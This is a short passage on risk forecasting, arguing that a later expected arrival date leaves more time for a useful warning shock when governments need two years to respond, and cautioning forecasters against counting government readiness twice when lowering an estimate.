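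The assumption that a shock can come too late to help has the opposite effect. If governments need two years to respond, a country facing arrival in three years has only one year in which a shock would be useful, while a country facing arrival in thirteen has eleven. The later date then lowers the risk by more than three points. Adding realistic complications therefore doesn't always make extra time look less valuable.

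A forecaster who lowers a risk estimate because the expected arrival date has moved later may also count the same benefit twice. In the original estimate, the forecaster may have already assumed that governments would respond to incidents, or averaged over early and late arrival. Before lowering the estimate, the forecaster would need to work out how much government readiness it already included, and by what date.
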